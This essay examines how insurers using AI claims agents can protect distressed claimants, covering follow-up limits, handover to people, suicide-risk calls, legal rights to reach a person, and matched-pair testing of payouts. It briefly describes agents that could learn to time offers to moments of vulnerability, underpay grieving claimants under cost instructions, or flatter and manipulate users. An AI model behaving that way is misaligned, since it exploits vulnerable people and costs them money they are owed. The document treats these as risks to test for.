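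1. **Pay the undisputed amount at once, without a release.** If an insurer accepts £12,000 of a flood claim and disputes the rest, it should pay the £12,000 and confirm in writing that the claim stays open. Utah treats any proven part of a claim as overdue after 30 days, according to ALFA International's *2023 Insurance Compendium Utah* (2023). Australia's current code is faster for people in urgent need, who can get an advance within five business days, though the insurer may choose to speed up its decision instead. Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Insurance claim delay* warns claimants to spend an advance carefully, because the rest may be in doubt. The agent should give the same warning.
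2. **Wait for the evidence, then put the final offer in writing.** The letter should show what the offer includes, what it leaves out and what happens if the claimant refuses. The agent can explain the letter by phone but should not take an acceptance during that call.
3. **Set no artificial deadline.** "This offer ends on Friday" is legitimate only if something outside the insurer's control ends on Friday. The agent must still mention real deadlines, especially the last date for going to court, which a claimant without a lawyer may not know.
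4. **Invite advice and leave time for it.** The Australian draft would make insurers suggest legal advice or financial counselling and give the number of a free debt helpline. The suggestion means little if the claimant can't get an appointment before she has to answer.
5. **Let the claim be reopened.** A 12-month review, with no need to repay the settlement first, suits property damage that appears late.

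Payers will resist the last step most strongly for injuries. An insurer pays partly for the certainty that a claim is over. If it could never close a claim, it would have to keep money in reserve for years and might offer less at the start. A narrower right would meet much of that objection. The driver could reopen her claim if her neck developed a problem not predicted in the medical report, but not because she regretted the amount she had accepted.

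The payer can also check on claimants itself. ASIC praised an insurer that piloted calls to customers six months after a cash settlement to ask how repairs were going and whether the money was enough. An AI agent could make thousands of these calls cheaply, but they would be useful only if the insurer was willing to act on the answers.

### Follow-up by an agent that never sleeps

A human adjuster with a hundred open files has no time to pester claimants, but an agent does. A polite reminder every other day for six weeks adds up to 21 messages. Australia's code requires an update at least every 20 business days but doesn't limit how often an insurer can contact a claimant. ASIC describes a customer who repeatedly told an insurer that they couldn't use its app and needed phone calls. The insurer kept sending automated app messages, more than twenty consultants handled the claim, and the customer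 was repeatedly asked for a list and photos of their possessions.

The agent should promptly tell the claimant any news about her claim, such as the date of a surveyor's visit or that a payment has gone out, because this doesn't press her to decide anything. If she hasn't responded to an offer, the insurer could allow one reminder after two weeks and another a month later, and then have a person get in touch. It should not treat her silence as acceptance or as a reason to close the claim.

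The agent should follow separate rules at night. A widow who calls at three in the morning should be able to ask what the insurer owes her or get help with an urgent problem. But the agent should not present a new offer at that hour, and if she tries to accept an old one, it should ask her to confirm the next working day. It should not call her at night unless she has asked it to. These precautions are based more on common sense than on experiments, but they delay the insurer by only a few hours.

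The insurer should also set the schedule in advance and apply it to everyone. If the insurer lets software choose the timing and rewards it for acceptances, the software may learn that people agree more often late at night or just before the rent is due. Claimants should be able to change or pause the schedule, for instance during the week of a funeral.

Long conversations can wear people down too. When an Australian insurer formally investigates a claim, the industry's code limits each interview to 90 minutes, with a five-minute break offered every half hour and normally at least 24 hours between interviews. Those limits were written for human investigators, who also get tired. An insurer whose agent spends an evening helping a homeowner list the contents of her burnt house should adopt similar limits, and save the list so that she can stop at any point.

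## Handing over to a person

Even a patient, well-timed agent will get calls that it should hand to a person, such as when a man says he can't see the point of going on, or a widow asks the same question for the fourth time. The flood agent's specification left valuations and refusals to a person, but the claimant also needs to know how soon that person will arrive, and the agent needs instructions for the wait. OpenAI advertises claims agents on Presence that "route complex or higher-risk cases to specialists". The insurer still has to decide which cases those are and employ enough specialists to take them.

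### Triggers and deadlines

| When a person must step in | Triggers | What the agent does until then |
|---|---|---|
| During the call | Danger to life, talk of suicide, or a request for a person | Stops the claim questions and stays on the line |
| Before the decision | A refusal, a final offer on a large or disputed sum, doubt about whether the claimant can make the decision, or signs that someone is pressuring her | Keeps the claim open, accepts nothing and books a call |
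| By the next working day | The same question three times, or distress that doesn't ease | Offers a person now or a call at a set time |

Someone who asks to speak to a person should not have to give a reason. The agent may ask whether anyone is in danger, because the answer determines how quickly a person must pick up, but it should not reply "I can help with that" and carry on. OpenAI cut handovers on its own support line within days, so an insurer should put this rule where the software that tunes the agent can't change it.

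A person should explain refusals, partly because claimants easily misread them. After the hurricanes of 2024, the US disaster agency FEMA wrote to survivors asking for insurance documents. The letters opened with "assistance not approved" in bold, and the words "no decision" appeared only later. Some survivors took the letters for a final refusal, according to *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, an April 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Officials had warned GAO years earlier that people who make this mistake may stop pursuing the money. When a refusal is real, a person can check that the claimant has understood it and tell her what evidence would change the decision.

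The law in England and Wales presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Someone lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. An agent can't assess capacity, but it can notice when a man agrees to a cash settlement and five minutes later asks what the call is about. It can then put the decision on hold and tell a colleague what he said. The person who takes over needs instructions too. The FCA found that some bank staff were unclear about what to do when a customer's capacity suddenly changed.

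Pressure from a relative is harder to handle, because the relative may be listening. Suppose a second voice supplies the caller's answers, and she then asks for the payout to go to her nephew's account. The agent should not mention its suspicion that she is being pressured. If the insurer requires a colleague to confirm every change of bank account, the agent can tell her that, and the colleague can arrange to speak to her alone.

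### Early, late or offered

For the less urgent triggers, the insurer has to decide when the agent should hand over the call. The agent can do so at the first sign of difficulty, keep trying until it has clearly failed, or offer a person and let the caller choose. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off. They are based on 150 of every 1,000 callers needing a person and each handover taking 20 minutes.

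| Rule | Calls passed on | Callers in need who reach a person | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 400 | 145 of 150 | 133 hours |
| Late | 110 | 90 of 150 | 37 hours |
| Offered | 200 | 125 of 150 | 67 hours |

The late rule costs the insurer the least, and an insurer that watches its containment rate will gradually move towards it. But under that rule, 60 people give up or accept an answer that doesn't help them. The early rule works well only if there are enough staff. With 70 hours of staff time available, 400 handovers would create a queue, and the people who needed help would have to wait in it with 255 who didn't.

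Offering to hand over to a person is therefore the best default for confusion or lingering distress. It fails the 25 people who need someone but say no, perhaps because they don't want to be a nuisance or expect a long wait. The agent can reduce that number by offering a call at a set time as well as a place in the queue. An offer is not enough for the more urgent triggers. For example, an insurer should have a person check a refusal even if the claimant wants to skip the check because she is too tired to talk to anyone else.

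Customers stuck with an agent that can't help them have become a political issue in the United States. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026), the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott complains of people trapped in AI chat loops. New York City has proposed rules against what officials and lawyers call the "doom loop" of irrelevant menus and unhelpful replies, according to *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026). Research on angry customers also favours handing over sooner. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic and colleagues found that a more humanlike chatbot left angry customers less satisfied because they expected more of it than it could do. They didn't test handovers, but an angry caller may well lose patience sooner with an agent that has a warm voice and a first name than with a plain one.

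Handing over too soon may also be a mistake, because some people would rather confide in a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people talked about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. Yang and Nyarko noted in their review that other studies have found no difference, and none of the interviewers in these studies owed the participants money. Still, a man who has told the agent about his gambling debts may not want the person who takes over to already know about them, so the agent should ask him what it may pass on.

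### When a caller talks about suicide

Payers that deal with deaths should expect these calls. Pitman and colleagues (2016) surveyed 3,432 bereaved young adults at UK universities and colleges. Those who had lost someone to suicide had 65% higher odds of attempting suicide after the death than those whose friend or relative had died suddenly of natural causes. People bereaved by suicide may have to phone a bank, a pension fund and a life insurer in the same week.

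Language models have handled plain statements better than ambiguous ones. McBain and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated how risky each question was. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but their behaviour on intermediate-risk questions did not track the clinicians' ratings. A life insurer's agent will get intermediate-risk questions too. A widow whose husband has killed himself may ask "Does the policy pay out after a suicide?", but so may a man planning his own death. The agent should find out whom the question is about before it explains any exclusion.

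OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave the desired response in 91% of a set of conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary calls should be lower. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested and may do better. But both tests used text, while a claims agent often works by phone, under instructions that are mostly about insurance. An insurer needs results for its own agent. However good those results are, it should not rely on the agent to manage a suicidal caller alone.

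The agent's part is to keep the caller safe and talking until a person takes over.

1. **Stop the claim.** The agent drops the policy number and the missing documents and responds to what the caller said.
2. **Ask directly.** "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is a better question than "Are you all right?" Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after people were asked. If the caller says yes, the agent asks whether they are in danger now and where they are.
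3. **Bring in a person without hanging up.** The agent tells the caller what it is doing, gives the colleague the caller's name, number and exact words, and leaves only when the two are talking.
4. **Call for emergency help if the danger is immediate.** The agent urges the caller to ring the emergency number and offers to connect the call. Sending help against the caller's wishes is a decision for a trained person, under a procedure the insurer has written in advance.

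The insurer should have someone on call for these conversations whenever the agent is answering the phone, including overnight, and that person should take them before any other call. If that person doesn't pick up, the agent should offer to connect the caller to a crisis line and stay on the line until somebody answers. The number is 988 in the United States, and the Samaritans are on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. Meanwhile, the agent should keep trying the insurer's staff, and one of them should call back as soon as they are free, even if the crisis line has already helped. The agent should not read out a number and hang up, or promise that somebody is coming unless someone has confirmed it.

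An agent that asks a grieving person how they are has started a conversation that somebody must be able to finish, even at night. A closed phone line with a recorded message doesn't create this duty, because it doesn't invite anyone to talk. An insurer without night staff might reply that an agent that gives out a crisis number is still better than a closed line, and for someone who was going to ring anyway, it probably is.

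The agent also must not use the claim to reassure the person. Telling a desperate man that his money will arrive on Friday may calm him tonight but make things much worse if it doesn't come. If a colleague really can deal with the mortgage payment in the morning, the agent can say so.

### A good transfer

A handover often fails at the moment it happens. The claimant waits, a stranger answers, and she has to describe the death again. An agent can avoid this by summarising the case aloud before it transfers the call. For the widow whose insurer was waiting for the coroner, it might say:

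"I'm passing you to Daniel Reid, who handles accident claims. I'll tell him that your husband died after a fall, that we've agreed to pay £60,000, and that you need £5,000 of it for the funeral by Friday. Is any of that wrong, and is there anything you'd like me to leave out?"

The summary lets her correct any mistake before it spreads through the file and decide how much Daniel knows. He can then begin with the funeral money and doesn't need to ask how her husband died. If the call goes to someone who values claims, the summary should leave out her distress and her finances, because support records must be kept separate from valuation records.

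If Daniel is busy, she needs his name, a direct way to reach him and a time when he will call. If the agent tells her "Daniel will ring between two and three tomorrow" instead of "Someone will be in touch", she can go to the undertaker without worrying that she'll miss him. If she does miss the call, he should try again and then send a message, and nobody should close the claim because she didn't answer.

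Callbacks also attract fraud. In *Thirty Seconds Of Your Voice Could Cancel Your Policy* (Hinton, 2026), Amrish Singh, who runs the voice agent company Liberate, says a criminal can clone a voice from 10 to 30 seconds of audio. He was worried about criminals phoning insurers, but they can phone claimants just as easily, particularly after a disaster in the news. The agent can give the widow a short code that Daniel will read out before he asks her anything.

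Most of all, Daniel must be able to do things the agent could not. If he can only read her the same screen, the transfer has wasted her time. He should be able to release the £5,000, cancel a pointless request for documents, order another search for policies, and ask a colleague to check a valuation. FEMA has moved a little in this direction. GAO reports that FEMA trained 269 staff to answer calls, work on cases and assess damage to homes, which separate teams used to do. For problems outside Daniel's authority, the insurer needs a named manager who can decide the same day. Some British banks have forums for unusual bereavement cases that do a similar job, as long as they meet often enough for someone who needs money this week.

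### FEMA's phones after the Texas floods

Any comparison between agents and people has to include the calls that people never answer. After floods hit the Texas Hill Country on 4 July 2025, survivors phoned FEMA's helpline to apply for aid. Frank (2026) reports in *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods* that the line received nearly 80,000 calls in nine days and that FEMA missed 58% of them. From 7 to 9 July it missed 78%, and callers who got through waited 61 minutes on average.

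By both FEMA's account and Michigan Public's, FEMA missed calls in Texas because officials had not kept enough call staff in place. FEMA told GAO that it had cut its reserve of extra call staff by about half after demand fell in early 2025. Michigan Public's *Federal records contradict what FEMA leader told Congress about Texas flood response* (2025) blames the Department of Homeland Security for letting funding lapse. The number of calls doesn't explain the missed calls. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, FEMA received about 85,000 calls a day, nearly ten times as many as in Texas, and missed 41%. In the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, it answered 99%.

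FEMA's acting head told Congress that staff had answered the "vast majority" of calls. A spokesperson later said he meant calls from people registering for aid, whom FEMA puts ahead of people with existing cases. FEMA says it answered 82.1% of registration calls on 7 July, when it missed 84.1% of all calls. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, told Frank he did not believe both figures could be right.

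They can be, but only if few callers were registering. FEMA answered about 2,600 of 16,400 calls that day. Even if all of those were registrations, there were at most about 3,200 registration calls, or one in five. That is possible, because Texas flood survivors had filed only 10,645 applications by the end of September, and FEMA says about 70% of applicants use its website. But it would also mean FEMA answered fewer than one in six calls from people with existing cases, some of whom may have been waiting for money since an earlier disaster.

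An agent that can open a claim is plainly better than a phone that nobody answers. FEMA is in the early stages of acquiring a virtual assistant, which it hopes will shorten the queues. The case for an agent is much weaker when nearly all calls are answered, as in Los Angeles, where FEMA answered 99% of them. An insurer that has cut its staff can't fairly use the resulting queue to argue for automation.

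### 100,000 claims in five days

Suppose a storm brings an insurer 100,000 claims in five days. An AI agent takes them all, and 10 to 15% of claimants need to talk to a person for 20 minutes. That makes 10,000 to 15,000 conversations, or about 3,300 to 5,000 hours of calls. If each handler spends five hours a day on the phone and the rest of the shift on notes and follow-up, the insurer needs about 130 to 200 handlers to keep pace. If people had to take all 100,000 calls, it would need more than 1,300.

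The agent has made an impossible job possible, but the job is still difficult, and the average doesn't show how bad the worst hours are. Singh says calls rose twentyfold as one recent Florida hurricane hit.

Now suppose the insurer has only 60 handlers, who can talk for a total of 300 hours a day, and 12,500 people are waiting. Clearing the queue will take about two weeks. If 500 of those people have nowhere to sleep, no medicine or no money for food, their calls would take 167 hours, so the handlers could reach all of them on the first day. If everyone had joined the queue at about the same time and the insurer took calls in random order, those 500 would wait a week on average. With so few staff, taking the urgent calls first would help these people more than modestly speeding up the whole queue.

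The insurer should first put through to a person callers in immediate danger, then those who lack shelter, medicine or money, and then those the agent can't serve properly, such as someone whose language it speaks badly. Spanish law gives priority on the phone to disabled people and anyone aged 65 or over. An age limit is easy to apply, but it would put a healthy 66-year-old with savings ahead of a couple sleeping in a car with a baby, so it works better for deciding between people with similar needs.

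FEMA's preference for new registrations makes sense when only staff can take them, because nobody gets any money until a case is open. That reason mostly no longer applies when an agent can register new claims at any hour. An insurer that brings in an agent should probably have its staff put stalled cases, such as that of a family whose hotel booking runs out tomorrow, ahead of new claims.

Everyone else should be given a date for the call. A claimant may not like hearing "A colleague will phone you a week from Thursday", but she can plan around it, and the agent can move the call earlier if her situation gets worse. The insurer can shorten the wait by training staff from other departments before the storm season and paying outside firms to keep people in reserve. It may be tempted to cut that reserve in a quiet year, as FEMA did.

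### Commonwealth Bank changes its mind

Firms can also cut too many staff in normal times. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025), calls rose and managers had to arrange overtime. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), the bank apologised to the staff and let them choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy.

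None of this proves that the bot failed. Calls could have risen for some other reason, and the bank kept the bot, reversing only the redundancies, under pressure from a union. It mistakenly treated a forecast fall in calls as if it had already happened. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes the bank as one of many firms to drop plans for automated support teams. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people, but a year later it was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

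An insurer should keep its claims-line staff until the agent has handled claims from at least one bad storm. Experienced adjusters are hard to replace because new ones need months of training. Although a bank that has cut too many people can restore 45 jobs within weeks, an insurer that discovers the same mistake during a hurricane cannot train replacements in time.

### Legal rights to a person

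California has passed the clearest American law on reaching a person, AB 1609. From 1 January 2027, a customer who asks a chatbot for a person must get one within 15 minutes or a callback booked within one business day (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026). The law applies on the phone and online to businesses with national revenue above $500 million, and forbids them to present a chatbot as human. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes a duty to try to reach a person in that time, which is weaker than a guarantee. The law defines a chatbot by its role in supporting the sale or delivery of goods or services. Lawyers may argue about whether that covers a claim under a policy, and even more about whether it covers a claim by an injured driver who never bought anything from the insurer.

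Federal proposals are less advanced. According to Senator Gallego's office, the Keep Call Centers in America Act would make firms disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) records that the Senate sent the bill to a committee on 29 July 2025, and it does not appear to have moved since. In April 2026 the telecoms regulator, the FCC, proposed a right to speak to an agent based in the United States. That proposal, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), targets foreign call centres and would do little for anyone claiming on an insurance policy.

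Spain's Law 10/2025 is stricter than California's. It lets customers ask for a person at any point in a chat with a bot, and companies must answer 95% of those requests in under three minutes on average (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor during the same call. Companies may not cut anyone off because the wait is long, and they must prove they comply. They have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to Monlex (2026).

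But a separate financial services law, which Law 10/2025 also amended, applies first to banks and insurers. That law bans firms from relying on automated answering alone and requires access to a human operator. It has no three-minute limit, requiring only that firms answer calls as soon as their resources allow, and it deals mainly with complaints departments. The general law fills any gaps, so a claimant could argue that the three-minute limit applies to her insurer too, but the insurer would have a good counterargument. Insurance claimants, who wait longest for a person after a flood, may therefore have a weaker right to reach one than someone querying an electricity bill.

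EU Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, has a similar weakness. It covers financial services sold at a distance, and gives consumers a right to human intervention when a firm uses chatbots or other online tools. The European Parliament says the right is meant to help people understand how a contract would affect their finances. Arthur Cox's *Distance Marketing Reforms Key Changes and Irish State of Play* says it applies before the contract begins, and the directive extends it further only in justified cases. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Rights for Financial Services Consumers Introduced* (2026) likewise describes Ireland's version as a right to speak to a person when buying. A widower claiming on his wife's life policy may therefore have no right to speak to a person, although a customer buying the same policy would.

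EU data protection law helps the widower more. It generally bars firms from letting software alone make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows an exception, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give his side and contest the result. The UK now permits more automated decisions but has kept the right to human intervention for significant ones. These rules don't get anyone a quicker answer on the phone, and they don't apply if a person has genuinely made the decision. But if software alone refuses the widower's claim, he can demand that a person review it, and European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision.

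## Testing the agent and checking what claimants receive

Nobody can spot a 2% shortfall in a single call, and the people who lose the money rarely complain. An insurer that wants to know whether its agent pays distressed claimants as fully as others has to measure this, using invented claims before launch and real payments afterwards.

### A matched-pair test, step by step

A matched-pair test runs the same claim twice and changes only the claimant's emotional state. For an agent that takes flood claims, each test claim needs a policy, a customer record, a list of what the water ruined and the correct payout. The list should include a few things the claimant will mention only if the agent asks, such as a lawnmower in the shed.

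*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of how well language models decide insurance claims, shows how to produce correct amounts in bulk. Its researchers broke policies and insurance law into yes-or-no rules, had experts define how the rules combine into a payout, and used them to build 3,780 motor, property and health cases. Four claims experts then worked through about a tenth of the case families without seeing the answers, and their amounts matched 96% of the time. A check like this is essential. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) had to correct 101 of the 580 customer service tasks they reviewed by hand. Injury claims have no single correct amount, so a panel would have to agree on a range.

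The insurer then runs each claim with calm, grieving, panicked and exhausted versions of the claimant. The simplest test changes one remark. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should share work, includes an invented motor claim in which the driver mentions in passing that the crash happened on the way to their mother's funeral. If the tester runs the claim with and without that remark and changes nothing else, a consistent difference in payouts must come from how the insurer's system reacts to it.

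Grief can also affect how much a claimant volunteers. An exhausted claimant may mention five ruined items when a calm one would mention eight, though both would answer truthfully if the agent asked about the rest. An agent that treats everyone identically will pass a test that changes only one remark, but it may still fail when grieving claimants volunteer less. Insurers should test both cases, because the UK standard for vulnerable customers concerns what those customers end up with as well as how firms treat them.

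Testers should also run each pair under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one telling the agent to keep claims costs down. The table gives invented results as a share of the correct amount.

| Instructions | Calm claimant | Grieving claimant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97% | 96% | 1 point |
| Keep claims costs down | 93% | 86% | 7 points |

Here the cost instruction lowers the result by 4 points for calm claimants and 10 for grieving ones. It is useful for an insurer to know how much damage one sentence could do, even if it never intends to write such an instruction, because staff and software will keep adjusting the agent after launch.

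Each test conversation needs a fresh copy of the claims system. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing voice agents on a utility company's billing line, so that a payment made in one call could not affect the next. The insurer should also run each claim several times, because language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice. In the billing-line test, which gave agents three attempts at each of 100 tasks, the median agent passed some attempts and failed others on 45 tasks. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) used four runs per task for the same reason.

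If the agent can't value claims, its conversation doesn't end in a payment. The insurer then has to use its normal process to value the list the agent recorded, and find out what it would offer and whether the claimant would accept.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Amount accepted | Money the claimant accepts ÷ correct amount, counting an abandoned claim as zero |
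| Benefits disclosed | Benefits the agent mentions ÷ benefits that apply |
| False statements | Statements per conversation that contradict the policy or the record |
| Pressure phrases | Statements per conversation that break any of the three rules on pressure |
| Abandoned claims | Valid claims that the claimant drops ÷ all valid claims |
| Missed handovers | Callers who needed a person and didn't reach one ÷ callers who needed one |
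| Needless handovers | Callers passed on without need ÷ callers who didn't need a person |

Test results overstate what claimants receive if they leave out abandoned claims. Suppose one grieving claimant in fifty gives up, and the other 49 receive everything they are owed. A tester who leaves out the abandoned claim will report that grieving claimants get 100% of the correct amount. Counting that claim as zero gives the real figure of 98%.

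The two handover measures have to appear together, because an agent can get a perfect score on one by handing over every call and on the other by handing over none. Meyer and colleagues designed all their tasks so that the agent could finish them alone, which made every handover needless. Agents handed over 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones. The two groups had different tasks, so anger may not explain the difference. A matched-pair test would have shown whether it did.

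### How satisfaction can rise while payments fall

A claimant can tell whether the agent was kind but usually doesn't know how much the insurer owed her, so her rating will depend heavily on the conversation. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) examined a large set of disputes between buyers and sellers. In some cases, the emotions people expressed explained about 35% of the variation in how they rated the outcome, without any information about what they had agreed to.

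People can also be satisfied because they wrongly believe the agent did what they asked. In the billing test, simulated callers believed they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed the task in 54% of them. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't check the record.

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, measured ratings and money separately. They created 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery firms, with AI models playing the customers. Another model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on personal treatment, process and outcome, and the researchers recorded how much goodwill money the agent offered. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro received guidance on procedure, its average score rose from 3.50 to 3.90, and the share of customers who walked away fell from 11% to 2%. Its score for the fairness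 of the outcome also rose, even though its average goodwill offer fell by 7%.

Giving customers less may have been an improvement, since goodwill payments are optional and Ng and colleagues found that agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. But a manager who looked only at the scores would not have known that customers were getting less. Acceptance rates can also mislead. In the hotel complaints, customers accepted a resolution from Llama 3.3 70B 76% of the time and from GPT-4o 77% of the time, although Llama offered only a quarter as much money.

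Satisfaction surveys also miss people who have given up. Suppose 80 of 100 claimants would rate the agent 4.5 out of 5 and the other 20 would rate it 2, for an average of 4.0. If those 20 abandon their claims before the survey goes out, the average rises to 4.5, while total payments fall by a fifth, assuming all the claims are the same size.

### How many pairs the test needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest shortfall the insurer wants to detect and on how much the difference between calm and distressed claimants varies from one claim to another. The usual formula is:

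pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the differences ÷ shortfall)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if there is no real gap. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a shortfall of the chosen size. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15% of the correct amount, the insurer needs (2.8 × 15 ÷ 2)², or about 440 pairs, to detect a 2% shortfall.

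Even a 2% shortfall is £160 on an average claim of £8,000, or £1.6 million over 10,000 claims. A standard deviation of 15% is plausible. If one distressed claimant in fifty gives up and the rest lose nothing, the average shortfall is 2% and the standard deviation is 14%. A pilot of about 50 pairs would give the insurer a rough figure for its own agent.

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a 1% gap takes about 1,760 pairs and a 5% gap about 70. Pairing greatly reduces the sample size. If the insurer gave calm and grieving claimants different claims, and payouts varied by 30% of the correct amount, it would need about 3,500 claims in each group to detect the same 2% gap.

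The full design needs about 590 pairs rather than 440, because comparing three distressed states with the calm one gives three chances of a false alarm and the test has to correct for that. Testing whether the cost instruction widens the gap by 2 points takes about 880 claims, if the gaps under the two sets of instructions vary independently. Running each claim in four states under both sets of instructions makes 7,040 conversations. The voice agents that Meyer and colleagues tested cost between 5 and 63 cents a call, so at 20 cents the agent's side of the test would cost about $1,400. Simulated callers, grading and repeat runs would add to that, but the total would still be small for an insurer.

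Each pair must come from a different claim. Running 44 claims ten times each reduces the effect of variation in the agent's answers, but a peculiarity in one policy will then affect ten results.

An insurer shouldn't treat finding no gap as proof of equal treatment. With 441 pairs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. If the measured shortfall is 0.5%, the true figure probably lies between a 0.9% advantage and a 1.9% shortfall, so the insurer can reasonably rule out a shortfall of 2% or more. The range extends to 2.4% if the measured shortfall is 1%, and the insurer then needs more pairs to rule that out.

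### What existing tests leave out

The best-known tests of customer service agents belong to the τ-bench family, which the AI company Sierra began in June 2024. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for changing records. The benchmark mainly checks whether the records are correct at the end of the conversation.

Scores differ widely between versions. GPT-5.1 led on airline tasks on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page in November 2026, with 80%. Banking is harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December, with 51.3%. For phone calls, Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best result rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text agents on the same tasks.

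These scores are useful because an agent that can't update a record correctly shouldn't be taking claims. But the benchmarks test tasks such as bank transfers and flight changes, which are either right or wrong. They don't measure partial success, such as recording eight of ten ruined items, or compare how an agent handles grieving and calm customers.

Singh and colleagues give each simulated customer an emotion that suits the request, chosen from 22 that include anxiety, helplessness and sorrow. Customers who lose patience can end the conversation. The best agent completed 78.6% of tasks on average, but only 66.5% on all three attempts. The main scores combine results across emotions, so they don't show whether a sad customer does worse than a calm one with the same request.

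*InsClaimBench* includes known payouts, which the others lack. The six models it tested made the right decision on whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. It also pairs claims that differ by a fact to test whether the payout changes as it should. A distress test needs pairs in which the change should not affect the payout. The models in *InsClaimBench* receive complete files and never talk to a claimant.

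Most tests of manipulation don't cover whether an agent manipulates people into giving up money they are owed. Huang and colleagues test whether an agent resists manipulation by the other side, but an insurer also needs to know whether its own agent manipulates claimants. It could adapt their list of 75 kinds of manipulative material as a checklist for its agent's replies. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) does test how chatbots treat their users, with 660 prompts designed to elicit habits such as flattery or favouring the developer's own products. The chatbots showed such behaviour in about half of cases, but the prompts don't involve anyone giving up money.

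The suicide-risk test by McBain and colleagues used single questions. VERA-MH (2025), from the mental health company Spring Health, has a model play a person at risk through a whole conversation, while another model grades the chatbot against criteria written with clinicians. An insurer could use the same method but would have to add claim-specific questions, such as whether the policy pays after a suicide. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) tests emotional support over time in 14 kinds of distressing situation and tracks how the user's emotions develop. An agent could do well on that test even if the claimant received thousands of pounds less than they were owed.

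An insurer can reuse parts of all these tests, but it will have to build the matched pairs itself.

### Simulated claimants are too easy to deal with

A test with thousands of conversations needs simulated claimants, which imitate people poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once and to accept mistakes without protest. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

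The choice of simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model playing the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The change was far larger in τ-Emotion-Bench. GLM-5.3 succeeded on all three attempts at 66.5% of tasks when a closely related model played the customer, but at 31.7% when a Qwen model did.

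Testing with one standard simulated customer can also hide which groups the agent serves worst. Seshadri and colleagues asked people in four countries to use a GPT-4o agent. In the United States, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%.

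Grief is probably harder to simulate than impatience. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) represents a customer's emotional state with five numbers, for frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence and stress. A dispute raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20. This is a convenient way to simulate an annoyed shopper, but it may not capture a widow who is calm for ten minutes, loses track of the question and then apologises for crying.

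Some of these faults affect both halves of a matched pair and partly cancel out. If the simulator is too polite both when calm and when grieving, the gap may still be about right. The error is worse if simulated grief is a few sad sentences followed by a perfect inventory, because the test will then miss a real gap. Simulated claimants may also accept or reject offers for different reasons than people do. Yang and Nyarko cite work in which people could easily exploit language models in negotiations through persistence and prompts designed to trick them, so a model playing the claimant might give in to pressure that a person would resist. A matched-pair test with simulators is therefore better for comparing two versions of an agent than for estimating how much real claimants lose.

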